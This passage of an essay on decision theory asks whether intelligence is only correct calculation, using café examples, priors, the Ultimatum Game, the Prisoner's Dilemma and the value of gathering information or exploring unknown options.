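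One reply is that evidence usually overcomes differences between priors, as it does for the first two agents. But this holds only for priors that allow learning, and an agent often has to act before it has much evidence. Another reply is to favour simple hypotheses, as Legg and Hutter did by giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. The LessWrong commenter did the same in a formal definition of intelligence. Favouring simplicity would rule out the third agent's prior, but somebody still has to choose the machine on which to measure simplicity, and there is no purely logical reason to expect the world to be simple.

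The simplest reply is to treat the prior as another input, alongside the utility function, so that logic again determines the right action. Nesov goes further and treats choosing a prior as part of describing an agent's preferences. But the third agent scores perfectly under the amended specification. If café A really has coffee 70 per cent of the time, going there is worth 7, so this agent loses an average of 1 a day by going to B, and most people would call it stupid for never noticing.

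The objection therefore still applies to the idea that intelligence is *only* correct calculation. An intelligent agent also has to start with assumptions that suit its world, or acquire them without deriving them from logic. Animals get some of these assumptions from evolution, and engineers can build some into a machine. If intelligence is the capacity to satisfy preferences under real constraints, a good prior counts towards it, but then we can judge an agent's intelligence only relative to the kind of world it lives in.

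### Splitting ten dollars

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose both care only about money. If the responder's policy is to refuse anything below $5, the proposer's best offer is $5. If she refuses only offers below $1, his best offer is $1. Almost any split can result from an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player could gain by changing policy alone.

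Game theorists often pick one of these equilibria by reasoning backwards. Once the proposer has offered one cent, the responder can get only one cent or nothing, so she should accept. The proposer knows this, so he should offer one cent. People rarely play this way. In many experiments, proposers have typically offered 40 to 50 per cent, and responders have often refused offers below 20 per cent. A responder who could visibly commit herself to refusing low offers would do better than one who reasoned backwards.

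*Conceptual problems with utility functions*, an essay posted online in 2018, argues that utilities alone don't settle such a game and that people settle it with their sense of fairness. The natural response is to put fairness into the utility function, but the essay answers that the amounts of money were then never the players' real utilities, and that utilities alone may not settle the real game either.

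For example, suppose the responder's utility is her own money minus half of the amount by which the proposer's share exceeds hers. An offer of $2 gives her 2 − 3 = −1, which is worse than nothing, so she refuses. An offer of $3 gives her 3 − 2 = 1, so she accepts. She is indifferent at $2.50. Adding fairness rules out the lowest offers, but every offer from $2.50 to $5 can still be an equilibrium. Another value could narrow this range, but the players might then need yet another. The essay concludes that values are partly in the decision procedure itself, not only in a ranking of outcomes.

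Readers disputed this. One thought the difficulty arises because each player's strategy depends on the other's, and has nothing to do with utility functions. Another pointed out that the result also depends on how well the players can predict each other, which people don't usually count as a value. The essay's author replied that players often can't predict each other but still have to act.

Expected utility theory gives an answer once we add the missing prior, the proposer's beliefs about the responder. Suppose he thinks that she would accept $1 with probability 0.2, $3 with probability 0.6 and $5 for certain. These offers are worth 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 and 5 to him, so he should offer $5. But this prior is unusual, because the responder's policy may depend on what she thinks he expects. If everyone in a community expects even splits, that expectation comes true, and so would a shared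 expectation that the proposer keeps $7.

The essay therefore shows that utilities don't always determine a choice between agents, but it doesn't show that a value has to settle the choice. A custom can settle it, as when drivers all keep to the left without anyone thinking the left is better. Simon concluded, more cautiously, that game theory has shown how difficult such situations are, because it is virtually impossible to define a single, unambiguous standard of rationality for them. People may agree on a standard for a particular game, but if someone prefers another, "we will have no logical basis for persuading him that he is wrong".

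Greater computing power can even leave both players in a game worse off. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. If they play a fixed number of rounds and can reason without limit, the only equilibrium is to betray each other every time. Each would betray in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Russell and Subramanian mention a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that if the players have too little memory relative to the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. So an agent's capacity to get what it wants can depend on who the other player is and how they reason.

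### Options that nobody has listed

The café agent cannot find out by reasoning alone whether A has coffee today. It has to go there, telephone or ask someone, and each of these uses time or other resources. An agent that could prove every theorem but never observed anything would be unlikely to get much of what it wanted.

Decision theory can treat gathering information as another action. Suppose café A has coffee on half of all days. Without checking, the agent goes to B and gets 6. If it telephones first, it can go to A on the days with coffee and to B on the others, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. It should therefore call if calling lowers its utility by less than 2. By the same formula, news that could not change what the agent does is worth zero. A participant in the discussion of utility functions gave a human counterexample, someone on holiday who will pay to find out whether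 they got a job, although they can't act on the news until they return. The commenter replied that such a person finds uncertainty unpleasant and is paying for relief. A utility function can include this preference about one's own state of mind.

So the need to gather facts doesn't refute the specification, but it does rule out the idea that agents are simply given the facts and differ only in how they reason. For example, the language models that Everitt and colleagues tested fell short partly because they took too few measurements.

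Unknown options are harder to deal with. In Simon's account of real decisions, people have to search for alternatives rather than starting with a list. Suppose café C, one street further on, always has coffee. An agent that has never heard of C correctly calculates that B is the better of its two options, and loses 4 units of utility a day. We could add "explore the next street" to its list. If exploring once reduces utility by 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a café like C, the agent gains 0.4 a day on average, so exploring is worthwhile if the agent expects to buy a drink on at least three more days.

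The 10 per cent has to come from a prior, and the agent can use that figure only because it can already describe what it hopes to find. The first people to roast coffee beans could not have included the taste of coffee in a list of outcomes. A theorist can add a vague outcome such as "something better than anything known", but logic doesn't determine how likely that is or where to look for it. Curious agents that try things more or less at random sometimes find such outcomes, and so get more of what they want. Their curiosity counts towards intelligence if intelligence is the capacity to satisfy preferences, but not if it is only the ability to calculate which item on a given list is best.
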